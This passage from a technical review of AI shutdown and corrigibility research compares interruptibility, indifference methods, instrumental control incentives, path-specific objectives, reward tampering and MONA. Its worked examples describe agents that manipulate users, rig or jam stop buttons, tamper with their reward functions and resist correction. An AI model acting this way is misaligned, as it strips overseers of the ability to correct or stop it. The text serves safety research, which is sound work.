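Their last test included REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm that adjusts its policy directly towards actions followed by high reward. The agent chose among three options worth 1, 0 and −1, but the environment favoured whichever options the policy made least likely. The evolution strategy learned to ask mostly for the worst option and earned 0.55. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa asked for the best one and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the best two and earned −0.54. It matched none of the four categories, and Langlois and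 Everitt left its behaviour for later work. Orseau and Armstrong had also left open whether such algorithms could be made safely interruptible.

The 2021 paper therefore made a real advance, because it can describe and predict deception of a supervisor who inspects the policy. Langlois and Everitt cite a practical example from William Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter on its actions. But the diagrams contribute less than the wider model does. Langlois and Everitt prove their results by comparing equations and use the diagrams to describe the incentives that follow. The full objective of Empirical Sarsa does not fit into a diagram with one decision. Orseau and Armstrong had already identified the 2021 paper's two algorithms that ignore interruptions, and the 2021 analysis does not cover the more general environments of the 2016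 paper.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) redrew Langlois and Everitt's model. Their arrow from the modification to the policy could suggest that an agent knows, before choosing an action, whether somebody will override it. The newer version uses one graph for individual decisions, which cannot depend on the result of an override, and another for the agent's general decision rule, which can adapt to how overrides work.

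### Interrupted robots in 2026

Some robotics researchers now want robots to learn from interruptions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, a method that treats the start of a human intervention as a negative reward. This makes sense if people intervene only when the robot has made a mistake, but a robot could avoid interventions without doing the task.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrates the difference with a simulated lander. A supervisor intervenes if the lander descends too fast near the ground, and a lander trained with RLIF avoids this by staying away from the ground. If the supervisor intervened after every departure from the best action, only the best policy would avoid interventions. If the supervisor objects to just one bad action, many policies avoid interventions equally well, and so would disabling the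 emergency stop if the robot could do that. Pronovost and colleagues get the lander to land by adding a penalty for departing from its previous policy, but their method still rewards it for avoiding interventions.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) combines the 2016 interruption scheme with the 2021 model to train simulated drones using PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. When a supervisor takes over, the method omits the policy update for any action the drone proposed but did not carry out. The value estimator still learns from what happens during the interruption, as Sarsa does, so training could in principle reward earlier actions that avoid interruption. The drones had little opportunity to learn this because interruptions in training came at random times. A supervisor who reacted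 to a drone's behaviour would remove that protection, just as replacing Armstrong's random event with a button did.

Conrad and colleagues mainly study what happens when the drone regains control. The drone relies on a memory of its recent observations, and being controlled by somebody else disrupts that memory. When they transplanted the memory of an interrupted drone into an otherwise identical uninterrupted flight, collisions rose by 4.6%. Clearing the memory made matters worse. They also tested three designs that tell the drone when somebody has overridden its last action. In a simplified two-dimensional simulation, the best design cut collisions after interruptions by 74% and mission failures by 69%. Orseau and Armstrong wanted interruptions to look like the agent's own decisions, but an agent with a memory may need to know about them to resume safely.

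Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe another weakness of agents that plan as if their button did nothing. Such an agent would not protect the button, but it might learn that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap a machine that ignored it. It would then expect to have to play dead after a press, which would lose it reward, so it would have a reason to persuade people or gain power in advance, much as Taylor's agent had a reason to pacify people who might bomb it.

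Ebtekar and Cohen's own agent hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected reward falls below a threshold. The agent usually plans as if this will never happen. Ebtekar and Cohen still expect it to be more robust because the trigger is internal, so a mentor can take over if something unexpected goes wrong. They concede that the agent might build a successor without this safeguard, and that the mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

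## 2019 to 2022: influence diagrams define an incentive to control, and objectives that remove it

Soares and colleagues proved that their agent will not give up any utility just to make a button press more or less likely. But the agent can still arrange for presses to follow bad outcomes, as it does when it builds the mechanical arm. To rule out both kinds of interference, designers need to define when an agent has a reason to influence a variable in any way. Researchers working with causal influence diagrams developed such a definition in three steps.

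In 2019, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* defined an agent as having an intervention incentive on a variable if it could expect more utility by also choosing how that variable is set. This includes variables that the agent cannot affect. For example, a program that recommends a daily calorie intake has an intervention incentive on the user's physical activity, even though its recommendation does not change how active the user is. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) counted only influence that runs through the agent's own decision. *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, called this an instrumental control incentive and gave the definition that later papers use.

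### An incentive to control a variable

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if influencing X is a means by which its decision raises its utility. Formally, given the agent's observations *o*, the incentive exists if every optimal policy satisfies

E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

for some alternative decision *d*. The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects from its best decision. The left-hand side takes two stages to calculate. First, work out what value X would have had if the agent had decided *d*. Then let the agent make its best decision after all, with all of that decision's other effects, but hold X at the value from the first stage. If the expected utility changes, some of the decision's effect on utility passes through X.

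Everitt and colleagues use the example of a program that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. Suppose it can show either a calm post or an inflammatory one that polarises the user.

| Post | User's opinions | Chance of a click |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | As the calm post leaves them | 0.5 |
| Inflammatory | As the inflammatory post leaves them | 0.8 |
| Inflammatory | As the calm post would have left them | 0.4 |

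The best policy is to show the inflammatory post, which is worth 0.8. That post would be worth only 0.4 if the user's opinions were what they would have been after the calm post. Because these values differ, the program has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing its utility instead on clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user. With these numbers, the program would then show the calm post. It would still have an incentive to control the predicted clicks, which keeps it useful.

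The definition leaves out side effects. If posts changed people's opinions but opinions had no influence on clicks, the program would have no instrumental control incentive on opinions, however much it changed them. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) adds the impact incentive, which covers influence whether it is instrumental or a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether an optimal policy would gain or lose from control over the variable.

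*Agent Incentives* also defines a response incentive, which an agent has on a variable if every optimal policy changes its decision in response to that variable. The designer of an off-button wants the agent to have no incentive to control the button before anyone has decided whether to press it, but to have an incentive to respond to it afterwards.

### What the graph can rule out

For a diagram with one decision, Everitt and colleagues prove that an instrumental control incentive on X is possible exactly when the graph contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility:

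**D → … → X → … → U**

By the theorem, the test is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the graph has no such path, no model with that graph has the incentive, whatever its probabilities. If no path leads from the decision to X, the decision can't affect X, and if no path leads from X to the utility, holding X fixed doesn't change the utility. Completeness means that if the path exists, at least one model with that graph has the incentive. For example, X might copy a decision of 0 or 1, and the utility might copy X. The agent then chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1, but it would get 0 if X had the value that follows from choosing 0. Because the test is complete, no other sound test that uses only the graph can rule out the incentive in more cases.

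A path therefore shows that an incentive is possible, but not that it exists. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an arrow between two variables allows an influence without guaranteeing one, so a diagram can establish only that an agent lacks an instrumental goal. The diagram also doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger. The test works only if the diagram is correct, so designers have to know the causal relationships beforehand. This is easier for the parts they build themselves, such as the agent's objective, than for the people around the agent.

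The graphical test is of little use for the 2015 method, because that method relies on quantities cancelling and removes no arrows from the diagram. Soares and colleagues add a correction to the agent's utility after a press, but the agent's first action still influences the button, and the button still influences the utility. The same path exists for an agent with no correction and for one with the fixed reward for stopping that they rejected. The test shows that an incentive is possible in all three cases, and only a calculation can show whether the correction removes it.

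Sometimes it does, as when the agent in the coin example builds a machine that presses the button half the time, regardless of how the coin lands. Shutting down is worth 0, so the correction is 5, the average value of a toss when nobody presses the button. The agent therefore expects 5 with or without a press. If the agent built the machine but the button stayed unpressed, as it would have without the machine, the toss would still be worth 5. The two sides of the definition are equal, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the button, even though the graph allows one.

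### The arm under the new definition

The arm presses the button only after tails, which changes the result. With the arm built, the agent's expected utility is 10, because the correction gives it as much after tails as it gets after heads. If the agent built the arm but the button behaved as it would have without it, the button would stay up, and the agent would get 10 after heads and 0 after tails, for an expected utility of 5. Building the arm is the only optimal decision, so by the definition the agent has an instrumental control incentive on its button.

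The result is different in the older and newer versions that rely on a random event. With Armstrong's wire or Taylor's die, a lost toss still counts as 0 even if the arm pushes the button, so the arm is worth only 5.

| Method | Arm built | Arm built, but button as it would have been without it | Incentive to control the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction in the 2015 corrigibility paper | 10 | 5 | Yes |
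| Armstrong's wire | 5 | 5 | No |
| Taylor's die, normal utility in the cases that count | 5 | 5 | No |

The result for the wire assumes that Armstrong's groups of worlds separate heads from tails and that a failed shutdown has no consequences. If a failed attempt lowers the agent's utility by 5, because people panic and try again, building the arm is worth only 2.5. Watching is then the best decision, worth 5, but it would be worth only 2.5 if the button behaved as it does when the agent builds the arm. The incentive therefore returns, now as a reason to keep people from pressing the button.

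Carey and Everitt (2023) write that indifference methods have been shown to remove the instrumental control incentive on the human's instruction, and they cite *Agent Incentives*. The main text of that paper does not discuss utility indifference, and the calculation for the arm contradicts the general claim. Carey and Everitt support the claim with a single diagram for both utility indifference and causal indifference, in which the agent imagines that its first decision has no influence on the instruction. But they also state that an agent with utility indifference maximises its normal reward conditional on receiving no shutdown instruction. Conditioning does not remove the arrow from the agent's decision to the instruction, so the diagram does not describe this agent.

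Their statement is correct for causal indifference. It also holds for the 2015 correction if a press carries no information about how good the outcome would otherwise be, as with the machine that presses at random. With one subtraction, the 2021 definition can thus detect managing the news. The 2015 theorem about the probability of a press could not detect it, and neither can the graphical test.

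### Objectives that leave out a path

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the graphical test to design objectives. If an incentive needs a path, designers can remove that path from a model and have the agent maximise utility in the modified model. The paper applies this idea to what it calls delicate variables. It is hard to write a good reward for a delicate variable, and deliberately influencing one can easily do harm. Examples are a person's political beliefs and the price of an asset, since deliberately moving the price may be illegal market manipulation.

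A path-specific objective counts a decision's effects along some causal paths and ignores those along others. Let *a* be the action the agent is considering, *ā* a default action and Z the delicate variables. The objective is

E[U_{a, Z_ā}] − E[U_ā]

In the first term, the agent takes action *a* and everything except Z responds to it, while Z develops as it would have after the default action. The second term is the same for every *a*, so it does not affect the choice. With the calm post as the default, the program that recommends posts scores 0.5 for recommending the calm post and 0.4 for recommending the inflammatory one, so it chooses the calm one.

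The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses the same kind of double calculation to diagnose an agent. Here the calculation is part of what the agent maximises. The altered model has no path from the action to Z, so the soundness theorem guarantees that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z, without anyone having to choose a compensation or check that it cancels.

Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route gets it there late, for a reward of 1. A short route would give a reward of 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into a river and then take the short route. The person's position is the delicate variable, and the objective holds it at its current value when the agent plans. Since pushing the person cannot clear the path in this calculation, the agent takes the long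 route.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average reward if barging lost it 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short route | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long route | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | Takes the long route unless it barges by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last column represents a penalty that the designers would want but may not know how to write. If the person is already in the river, the agent takes the short route, even if it put the person there by accident. The agent responds to the current value of the delicate variable and ignores only the effect of its next actions on that variable. An agent with a shutdown button needs the same combination, because it should not plan to change the button's state but should obey once somebody has pressed it.

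### Treating the button as delicate

Farquhar and colleagues do not discuss the 2015 examples, but their formula applies to them. If the button is the delicate variable and watching the coin is the default action, the button stays up in the calculation whether or not the agent builds the arm. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, no more than watching, so the agent has no incentive to manage the news.

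For the construction machinery, let *p* be the probability of a press after the default action, and give the agent its normal utility without a press and its shutdown utility after one, with no correction. Machines that ignore the button are worth 100 without a press and −1,000 with one, while machines that obey it are worth 99 and 0. The agent compares

100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* with 99(1 − *p*)

and makes the machines obey if *p* is above about 1 in 1,000. With Taylor's die, this choice depends on a weight that the designers pick. Here it depends on how often people would press the button in the default case, which the designers may be able to estimate. But if presses are rare enough, the agent still builds machines that ignore them.

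The objective also prevents some of the bad bets, but the agent uses the correct probability of a press only when its action does not affect that probability. If people will press the button with a probability of 99.9% whatever the agent does, the agent uses that probability and refuses a bet that wins 1 without a press and loses 100 with one. But suppose people would press the button 10% of the time after the default action and 90% of the time after the agent's preferred action, because that action alarms them. The agent still calculates with 10%, so it accepts a bet that wins 1 without a press and loses 5 with one. It expects to gain 0.4 on average but actually loses 4.4.

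It also matters which variables the designers treat as delicate. If they include only the button, an alarming action still makes people reach for it, but the agent calculates as if the button would not respond. This gives the agent the reason Taylor described for pacifying people. Also including people's wish to stop the agent removes this reason, because the agent then plans as if people felt the way they would have after the default action, and so ignores how much its plan will alarm them.

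### How far the framework unifies earlier proposals

Farquhar and colleagues claim to unify and generalise six earlier proposals. These include rewarding the agent according to a frozen model of the user's preferences, learning a reward function that the agent cannot influence, and Taylor's method of maximising a quantity while ignoring effects through some channel. For each proposal, they identify the delicate variable and the rule that supplies its values. The values may come from simulating a trusted default policy, forecasting how the variable usually changes, or freezing it at its present value.

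Several of the six are straightforward to translate. A frozen preference model, for instance, is the objective with Z held at its initial value. Others fit less well. One proposal moves a population of learning systems between environments so that they do not benefit from the changes they cause. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it only weakens the incentive, because it reuses the environments after a number of steps. Another, decoupled approval, takes its default behaviour from the agent's current policy, but Farquhar and colleagues say the usual convergence guarantees require substituted values that do not depend on that policy.

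In a 2016 post, Taylor had already proposed the central rule, which is to work out how the channel would behave after some natural decision and evaluate every option on that basis. Taylor mostly considered single decisions. Farquhar and colleagues extend the rule to many time steps, where delicate and robust variables influence each other, and prove that it removes the incentive. They also compare ways of choosing the default. Their agent starts again from the present state of the world at each step, so it notices a button press that has actually happened. Armstrong's 2017 agent could ignore such a press, because it responded to what people would have chosen after a default action.

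Carey and Everitt later described causal indifference as a special case of a path-specific objective, with the path from the agent's first decision to the instruction removed. This is right if the delicate variable can take its values from a distribution that the designers choose. Armstrong's wire is also a special case, with the signal always blocked. The 2015 correction is not, because conditioning on an unpressed button removes no path. *Path-Specific Objectives* does not include it, and does not cite Armstrong's 2010 report, the 2015 corrigibility paper or *Safely Interruptible Agents*.

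### When removing the incentive is not enough

An agent without an incentive to influence something can still influence it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable stable if such side effects are unlikely to do harm, and their method is safe only for stable variables. They compare stability to the protection a file repository has when people must type its name before deleting it, which prevents accidents but not deliberate damage. A path-specific objective removes the incentive to do deliberate damage, but the variable must still be robust against accidents.

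Farquhar and colleagues' main experiment used an existing simulation in which neural networks recommend ten types of articles to ten types of users. Users who get good recommendations return more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best-performing networks replace the worst, which rewards networks that make their users more predictable. The researchers therefore scored the networks as if users' preferences had not responded to the recommendations, but let users' loyalty change as usual.

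Over 100 runs, preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. Simulating a default policy worked slightly better than the two simpler ways of choosing the default. But preferences still drifted under all three, and drifted somewhat even when the networks recommended articles at random. An accurate system shows people more of what they already like, which in this simulation strengthens their tastes whether or not the system benefits. Farquhar and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which the content that interests a person most also radicalises them.

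The objective is also hard to measure. Suppose the agent's action affects a robust variable S, which affects the utility both directly and through Z. The formula uses the value of S under the agent's action along one path and its value under the default action along the other, and no single experiment can show both cases. Designers therefore cannot estimate the objective from experiments alone, except for effects over a single time step. They can compute it in a simulation, or approximate it with further assumptions about how the two cases are related.

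### Tampering with the reward function

People can correct an agent by updating its reward function as well as by pressing a shutdown button. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat an agent that prevents such an update as tampering with its reward, and note that this part of reward tampering overlaps with corrigibility. They illustrate it with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on tiles that change the reward function directly.

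An ordinary reinforcement learner changes the function so that it rewards both, and then collects both. One remedy is to have the agent judge all future states by the reward function it has now. At time *k*, it maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of R(S_t; Θ_t), where Θ is the part of the reward function that can change. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying machines. The agent then gains nothing directly from a more generous function, but its behaviour still depends on whether it considers that a new function would change its later actions:

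| Agent | Attitude to later changes of its reward function | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | Expects to benefit from a more generous function | Changes the function, collects both |
| Uses its current function and anticipates changes | Expects a different function to redirect its later actions | Avoids the user, collects rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores changes | Plans as if it would keep the same function | Accepts the correction, collects diamonds |

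Everitt, Hutter and colleagues credit Orseau and Armstrong's interruptibility work with the idea behind the agent that ignores changes to its reward function. They use the diagram to prove that this agent has no instrumental goal to influence the function, under two assumptions. The function must affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions, and the reward must depend only on the state of the world, not on later versions of the function. Both assumptions can fail in practice. For instance, if other agents can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

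An agent that ignores changes to its reward function has no reason to protect that function from accidents, just as an indifferent agent has no reason to protect its button. It also doesn't prepare for corrections. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore consider agents that try to learn the intended reward function by a process whose expected result they cannot influence. Such an agent can plan for several possible reward functions, which may make it more careful about side effects. But it still has a reason to learn faster, perhaps by forcefully interrogating the user. If it learns from what the user would have said under a safe default policy, it can ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy. Taylor found the same flaw in Armstrong's default action.

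Everitt, Hutter and colleagues acknowledge that most of the design principles in their reward-tampering paper come from earlier work. They state the assumptions under which each principle removes a particular instrumental goal, and sort nearly all of the principles into two techniques. Designers can evaluate the future with the present version of a sensitive variable, or make the reward depend on a hidden variable that the agent cannot affect. As a possible compromise, they suggest an agent that learns its reward function but ignores the possibility that people will change the learning process. The user could then switch the learning off if it went wrong, and the agent would have no reason to prevent this.

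### Holtman's planning worlds

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) is the clearest case of an indifference method rewritten as a diagram. Holtman draws two diagrams for each agent, one of a learning world and one of a planning world. The learning world represents the agent's real surroundings, where it gathers data, and the planning world is a deliberately altered copy. The agent works out the best action for the planning world, then carries it out in the real one.

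In one design, people can send the agent a new reward function through an input terminal. Suppose the agent's current function counts the paperclips it makes. It can make 10 paperclips now, or use the terminal to enter a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 at the next step. An agent that plans in an unaltered copy of the world enters the new function, and would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. Holtman therefore redirects the arrows in the planning world so that the first reward function determines all later rewards. With this change, the agent expects a reward of 10 for making the paperclips and no reward for entering the new function.

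He defines an agent as indifferent to a variable if its expected utility in the planning world stays the same whatever mechanism sets that variable. The agent is guaranteed to be indifferent if no path runs from its decision through the variable to its utility. For the 2015 agent, his definition gives the same answer as the instrumental control incentive. The agent's expected utility falls from 10 to 5 if some other mechanism keeps the button up after the agent has built the arm, so the agent is not indifferent to the button.

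Holtman states that the redesigned agent behaves exactly like one he had defined earlier, which had a balancing term in its reward, following Armstrong's indifference methods. The earlier version needed dense proofs to establish its safety properties, which a reader can see in the diagram from the missing paths. This makes the design easier to check but removes no failures, because the behaviour is the same. The redesigned agent also closely matches the agent in the reward-tampering paper that uses its current reward function and ignores changes to it, since Holtman removes the arrows that would let later actions respond to a new function.

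The agent with an emergency stop button uses a planning world in which the button has no effect. Holtman warns that it may still have indirect reasons to interfere with the button. For example, it may calculate that people would make more paperclips if it threatened to kill them, and that the threat would work better if they could not reach the button. The agent has no such reason if it expects its overseers to always reach the button first. Holtman also adds a mechanism that stops the agent if it expects too much utility, which might block a plan it expects to be spectacularly successful. He recommends several independent safeguards because he thinks none can reduce the risk to zero.

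The agent with the input terminal still has the weakness that Wentworth saw in Holtman's 2019 design. Later signals have no value in the planning world, so the agent has no reason to give up even one paperclip to make the machines it builds obey those signals.

Critics of Holtman's earlier proofs replied online that the claims in the abstract went far beyond what any formal property could establish. One objected that nobody knows how to make an advanced agent's model of the world distinguish a person pressing a button from a rock falling on it, and that indifference is necessary for corrigibility but not sufficient. Holtman answered that the agent doesn't need to make that distinction, because any press should stop it and an occasional accidental stop is acceptable. He also said that he had proved particular properties under stated conditions and had never offered a guarantee for every possible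 world. His answer addresses the objection about the rock, but it leaves open whether an agent that met all the 2015 desiderata would be corrigible in the broader sense his critic had in mind.

### Training without long-range incentives

Most of this research is theoretical. Carey's thesis, which collects much of it, contains worked examples but no experiments on AI systems. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that restricts incentives in a related way. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes a series of actions that together earn reward in a way its designers did not intend.

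Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow later. MONA trains each action only on the reward for its own step, which consists of two parts:

r = r^I + r^A

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. The system can still learn to take useful first steps in a long task, but only if the overseer recognises them as useful.

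Suppose a system could jam its stop button now and gain a reward of 10 later by working uninterrupted. Ordinary training would credit the jamming with that later reward. Under MONA, jamming the button brings no immediate reward, and an overseer who understands what has happened will disapprove. *MONA* argues similarly that strategies the overseer cannot understand get no extra approval and probably have drawbacks, so the system has no reason to learn them.

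In diagram terms, this training cuts the paths from each action to all later rewards, whereas a path-specific objective cuts only the paths through variables the designers have marked as delicate. MONA therefore does not require a list of delicate variables or a simulation of a default action. However, the system's foresight depends on the overseer's judgement, and the system can still exploit an error in the reward within a single step, for example by misleading the overseer about what it has just done. *MONA* accepts this trade-off because single-step reward hacking is easier to address.

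## 2023: the old and new proposals compared in one causal model

The 2015 model of the shutdown problem leaves out the human's utility, so researchers can use it to show that an agent obeys but not that anyone is better off. Carey and Everitt put the human's utility U at the end of their causal chain, D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U, and use the model to analyse three earlier methods and a new one. They treat 0 as neutral utility and call a policy beneficial if the human's expected utility is at least 0.

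In the chatbot example, the user is equally likely to like or dislike the chatbot. If the chatbot continues, the user gets a utility of 1 if they like it and −1 if they don't. If it stops, the user gets 0. Users ask for what they want unless the chatbot manipulates them, in which case they ask for the opposite. A chatbot that leaves the user alone and then obeys gives an expected utility of 1/2.

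### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

Obedience: P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1

Vigilance: if E[U | pa_H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa_H], then H=0

Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

Obedience means that the agent, and any agents it has created, shut down whenever the human asks. Because the formula uses an intervention, it also covers requests the human would never make. A policy is weakly shutdown instructable if it meets the other two conditions but obeys only requests that can occur.

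Vigilance concerns the human. Here pa_H is what the human knows when making the request, and U_{S=0} is the utility they would get if the agent shut down. A vigilant human asks for a shutdown whenever they have reason to expect the agent's policy to leave them worse off than a shutdown would. They may also ask unnecessarily, so someone who always asks is vigilant. The agent's behavior must keep the human vigilant with probability 1.

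A cautious agent is one that people can shut down at any time without expecting a loss. Without this requirement, an agent could make itself so indispensable that stopping it would do more harm than letting it continue, and then even a vigilant human would not ask it to stop.

The proof that these conditions guarantee a benefit considers the circumstances in which the human would be better off with a shutdown. There, a vigilant human asks for one and an obedient agent complies. In all other circumstances, the agent's policy is at least as good for the human as a shutdown. Averaging over all circumstances gives

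E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

where the second step is caution. An example shows why the proof needs all three conditions. Suppose that good and bad circumstances are equally likely, that carrying on is worth 8 in good ones and −20 in bad ones, and that a shutdown is normally worth 0.

| What goes wrong | Utility in good circumstances | Utility in bad circumstances | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
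| Nothing | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| The human does not ask for a shutdown when it is needed | 8 | −20 | −6 |
| The agent ignores the request | 8 | −20 | −6 |
| A shutdown would cost the human 30 | 8 | −20 | −6 |

In the last row the human is vigilant and the agent is obedient, but the human prefers losing 20 to losing 30 and lets the agent continue.

Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had already turned the 2015 requirements for corrigibility into mathematical properties. Holtman proved that agents with an added safety layer have these properties in a large class of worlds without hostile forces. But the requirements leave out the human's utility, so Carey and Everitt's proof that the human benefits is new.

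### How the definition differs from the 2015 one

Obedience covers most of what Soares and colleagues wanted from a corrigible agent, because a request has to result in S=0, which means the agent's machines have stopped too.

Shutdown instructability rules out only some manipulation. An agent that meets the definition cannot use threats, lies or silence to avoid a shutdown that the human needs. But Carey and Everitt point out that such an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as they are still better off overall. The definition also concerns what an agent does, whereas the 2015 definition partly concerns what it tries to do. Testers can therefore check the newer definition without examining the agent's internal workings, but the result applies only to a particular agent with a particular human.

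The definition also allows an agent to cause its own shutdown. One example is the agent that gives up its steady work for a lottery ticket and builds an arm to press the button if the ticket loses. If a press by the arm counts as a request and a shutdown is worth 0, this agent meets all three conditions. It obeys, it can always be stopped without loss, and nobody fails to ask for a shutdown they need. The human's expected utility is 0.001, so the policy is beneficial. An agent can therefore be shutdown instructable and still manage the news, which violates the 2015 requirement not to cause a press.

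### What each kind of indifference needs

Carey and Everitt's pseudocode for utility indifference contains an error. In the 2015 method, the agent's utility after a press is the shutdown utility plus the correction f. The last line of the pseudocode instead gives the agent

R^N + f

after a request to shut down, where R^N is the utility of normal work. It should be R^S + f, where R^S is the shutdown utility. If normal work is worth 100 and a shutdown 20, f is 80. As printed, the formula would give the agent 180 for ignoring the request and carrying on, compared with 100 if nobody had asked it to stop. It would therefore disobey shutdown requests and try to provoke them. The surrounding text and the proof both use R^S correctly, so this is a misprint and does not affect the results. Carey repeats it in his thesis.

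Propositions 16 and 17 in the paper state when each method produces a shutdown instructable policy. In both, R^S is a penalty of *k* for failing to shut down, and designers can make *k* as large as they need.

| | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | The human stays vigilant after any first decision that is best for normal work, given a request to carry on | The human stays vigilant under any optimal policy, if *k* is large enough |
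| Ability to obey | Any first decision that is best for normal work leaves the agent able to obey | At least one policy obeys |
| Chance of each request | Above zero under every policy | No condition |
| Caution | Every policy is cautious | Any optimal policy is cautious, if *k* is large enough |
| Result | The agent obeys requests that can occur | The agent also obeys requests that would never occur |

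The construction machinery example shows why the second row matters. An agent with utility indifference builds the machines that ignore the button, because they are worth 100 instead of 99. Its later decisions cannot stop these machines, so Proposition 16 does not apply. Proposition 17 requires only that the agent could have built machines that obey. Under causal indifference, the agent compares 100 − *k* with 99, so it builds the obedient machines if *k* is above 1.

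The proof uses a much larger *k* because it has to cover every way of disobeying. If the best normal result is worth 100 and some policy disobeys 1% of the time, the proof requires *k* to be above 20,000. The agent would then give up as much as 200 units of normal utility, twice what its work is worth, to remove that 1% chance of disobeying. Soares and colleagues had warned against preserving shutdown at all costs for this reason. A smaller penalty may be enough in practice, but the proposition gives designers no method for choosing one.

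Causal indifference doesn't need the condition on the chance of each request because it uses an intervention. An expectation given H=1 is undefined if H=1 never happens, but do(H=1) is still defined. The intervention also makes the agent plan for a shutdown request even in situations where nobody would make one, which is why causal indifference leads to full obedience.

The improvement with the machines comes from the fixed weight on shutdown, not the intervention. Carey and Everitt credit causal indifference with this improvement but do not mention managing the news, the failure that the intervention repairs. They therefore understate what the change from conditioning to intervening achieved.

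The main weakness of both propositions is their assumption, in the first row of the table, that an agent with no interest in influencing the request will leave the human vigilant. Carey and Everitt call this a bridging assumption and give an example in which it fails.

### An agent that manipulates for other reasons

In the example, an agent first decides whether to manipulate a user (D₁=1) or leave them alone (D₁=0). The user is equally likely to want the agent to continue (L=1) or to stop (L=0). If left alone, the user asks for what they want. Manipulation works half the time, and when it does, a user who wants the agent to stop doesn't say so.

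The printed formulas do not match this description. They are

H = L and (D₁ or ε), U = S(3L − 4)

where ε is 1 if manipulation would work and 0 otherwise. Under these formulas, a user who wants the agent to stop always says so, and a user who wants it to carry on loses 1 when it does. Swapping "and" with "or", and the 3 with the 4, gives

H = L or (D₁ and ε), U = S(4L − 3)

This matches the description and produces the expected utility of −1/4 that Carey and Everitt report. The agent obeys in every case below.

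| User | Probability | Utility if left alone | Utility if manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the agent to carry on | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wants it to stop, manipulation would fail | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants it to stop, manipulation would work | 1/4 | 0 | −3 |
| Expected utility | | 1/2 | −1/4 |

The agent's normal reward is γ for manipulating the user plus 1 for carrying on, where γ is any positive number. With utility indifference, the agent maximises this reward given a request to carry on, so manipulating scores 1 + γ and leaving the user alone scores 1. With causal indifference, it maximises the reward under do(H=1) plus a weighted shutdown reward under do(H=0). It can get the best shutdown reward by obeying, whether or not it manipulated the user, so manipulating still scores γ more. Both agents therefore manipulate the user, who would have been better off if somebody had switched the agent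 off at the start.

Both agents manipulate the user because the act itself earns the reward γ, not to avoid a shutdown. A chatbot might likewise be rewarded for flattery that keeps people talking. The influence on the user's request is a side effect, and indifference removes only the agent's reasons to influence the request. So an agent can have no instrumental control incentive on the request and still ruin the user's ability to make the right one. The 2015 agent already had this flaw, and the intervention does not remove it.

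### When people change their minds

An agent might also serve people well without following instructions, by working out for itself when they would be better off if it shut down. Carey and Everitt call this shutdown alignment. In their first chatbot example, the chatbot could manipulate the user into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then do the opposite of what they ask. The user's expected utility is then 1/2, the same as with an honest and obedient chatbot.

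A result by Smitha Milli and colleagues, cited in *The Veto Variable* (2026), gives this approach some support. It shows that an agent can do better by acting on people's underlying preferences than by following their literal instructions if those people are not perfectly rational. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning uses this approach by having an agent learn a person's goals from their behaviour while helping to achieve them. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, studies when such an agent would let a person switch it off. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the 2017 paper's main insight is that the agent will allow this only if it is uncertain about its own utility and treats the person's action as evidence about that utility. Later work found that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist being switched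 off.

Carey and Everitt describe how this approach can fail. An agent distorts what a user says about their preferences and then corrects for the distortion. The correction works if the agent knows how the distortion changes the user's answers, but if the agent is wrong about that, it acts on the wrong preference.

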